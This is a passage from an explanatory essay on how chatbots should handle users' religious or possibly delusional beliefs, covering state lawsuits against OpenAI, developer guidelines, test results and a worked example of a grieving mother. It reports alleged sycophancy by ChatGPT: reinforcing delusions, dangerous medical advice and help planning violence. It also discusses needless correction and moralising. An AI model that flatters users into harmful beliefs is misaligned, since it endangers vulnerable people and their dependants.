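Agreement of this kind is also at issue in lawsuits against OpenAI. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company in their state courts. According to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) adds that the states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws and allege that the chatbot encouraged paranoia.

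These are allegations. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The research supports the general claim that chatbots, including older versions of ChatGPT, have reinforced delusions, but it cannot show what happened to a particular user or whether OpenAI misled the public about the risk.

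### When correction imposes a worldview

A model can also be too quick to correct people. Many people find comfort in thinking that a death was part of God's plan or that karma will eventually balance an injustice. A model that corrects them every time takes a side on questions that evidence cannot settle. It may also take the same side with everyone, since the models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested professed less belief in purpose than people do. Because more than a billion people use AI, a small push in one direction could affect many people's beliefs.

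This argument is strongest when the belief comforts the person who holds it and harms nobody else. It gives a model little reason to agree with the mother in the example, because her belief torments her. It is also weaker when the belief is about someone else. If a user says that a neighbour's paralysed son earned his injury in a past life and so needs no help, the belief could harm the boy. Even then, a model could reply from within the user's tradition, in which helping the unfortunate earns good karma, as White and Willard point out.

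Ordinary faith can be hard to tell from the start of a delusion. The script for a simulated user in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot safety, includes the remark "maybe my cousin's illness is a test". A mentally healthy churchgoer could write the same words. The warning signs in the script are that the user also sees patterns nobody else can see, takes the chatbot's replies as divine confirmation and trusts it over a therapist. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) likewise notes that the chatbot often becomes part of what the person believes.

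A model could therefore respond to these signs without challenging the religious belief. For example, it could say that its replies come from a computer program, not from God, and encourage the user to keep seeing the therapist.

### What developers' guidelines ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, sets a strict standard of honesty that forbids even white lies. In one of its examples, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not necessarily say that nothing could have been done. It can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared.

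The mother's case is easier in one respect, because a model can tell her without hedging that the affair had no effect on the boy's leukaemia. Complete reassurance to the pet's owner could be false, because the owner might really have been able to prevent the death.

In another example, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the answer clearly describes a practice and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of it. By the same reasoning, a model could explain what a religion teaches about suffering without endorsing or disputing it. The document calls for more care when a practice could cause harm, as with alternative medicine. It also discourages moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, and warns that if Claude nudges the many people it talks to towards its own views, this could have an outsized effect on society.

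OpenAI's rules for its models, called the Model Spec, address this problem through guidance on mental health. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* describes an update telling models to avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may relate to mental or emotional distress. Read literally, this could cover a grieving person's belief in providence, which is hard to support with evidence, but a model can avoid affirming a belief without contradicting it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an early-2025 version of the rules also told models not to be sycophantic and to assume an objective point of view.

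The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the share of ChatGPT's responses to psychosis-related prompts that followed the company's rules rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company's mental health tests deliberately use difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the 27% figure does not describe ordinary conversations.

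### Combining respect and accuracy

A model can more easily be both respectful and accurate if it treats a message as several claims instead of one belief to accept or reject. The table splits the mother's message into claims this way and adds one dangerous claim.

| Claim | Can evidence settle it? | A respectful and accurate response |
|---|---|---|
| The affair caused the leukaemia | Yes, for any physical cause | Say plainly that it did not |
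| The date cannot be chance | Mostly | Explain gently why such matches are common |
| God has a purpose in this | No | Ask what she believes, or describe what her religion teaches |
| Stopping chemotherapy would show faith | Yes, for the medical result | Say that it would endanger her son, and urge her to talk to his doctors |

The first two responses could still upset her. The last one should be firm even if it upsets her, because a model can respect her beliefs and still warn her about a danger to her child.

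Measures of sycophancy can't show whether models achieve this balance, because they count only false agreement. A model that contradicted every believer would score very well on them. A fairer test would include both beliefs that comfort people and beliefs that torment them, and would also count needless corrections as failures. Chaplains and doctors could grade the replies together, since neither group is expert in both pastoral care and medicine.

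The hardest case is when the mother asks directly whether the model thinks God is punishing her. Describing various religious teachings would look like an evasion, and Askell and Carlsmith reject deliberately vague answers of that kind. The model can be truthful, brief and kind by saying "I see no reason to think so", which does not require her to give up her faith.
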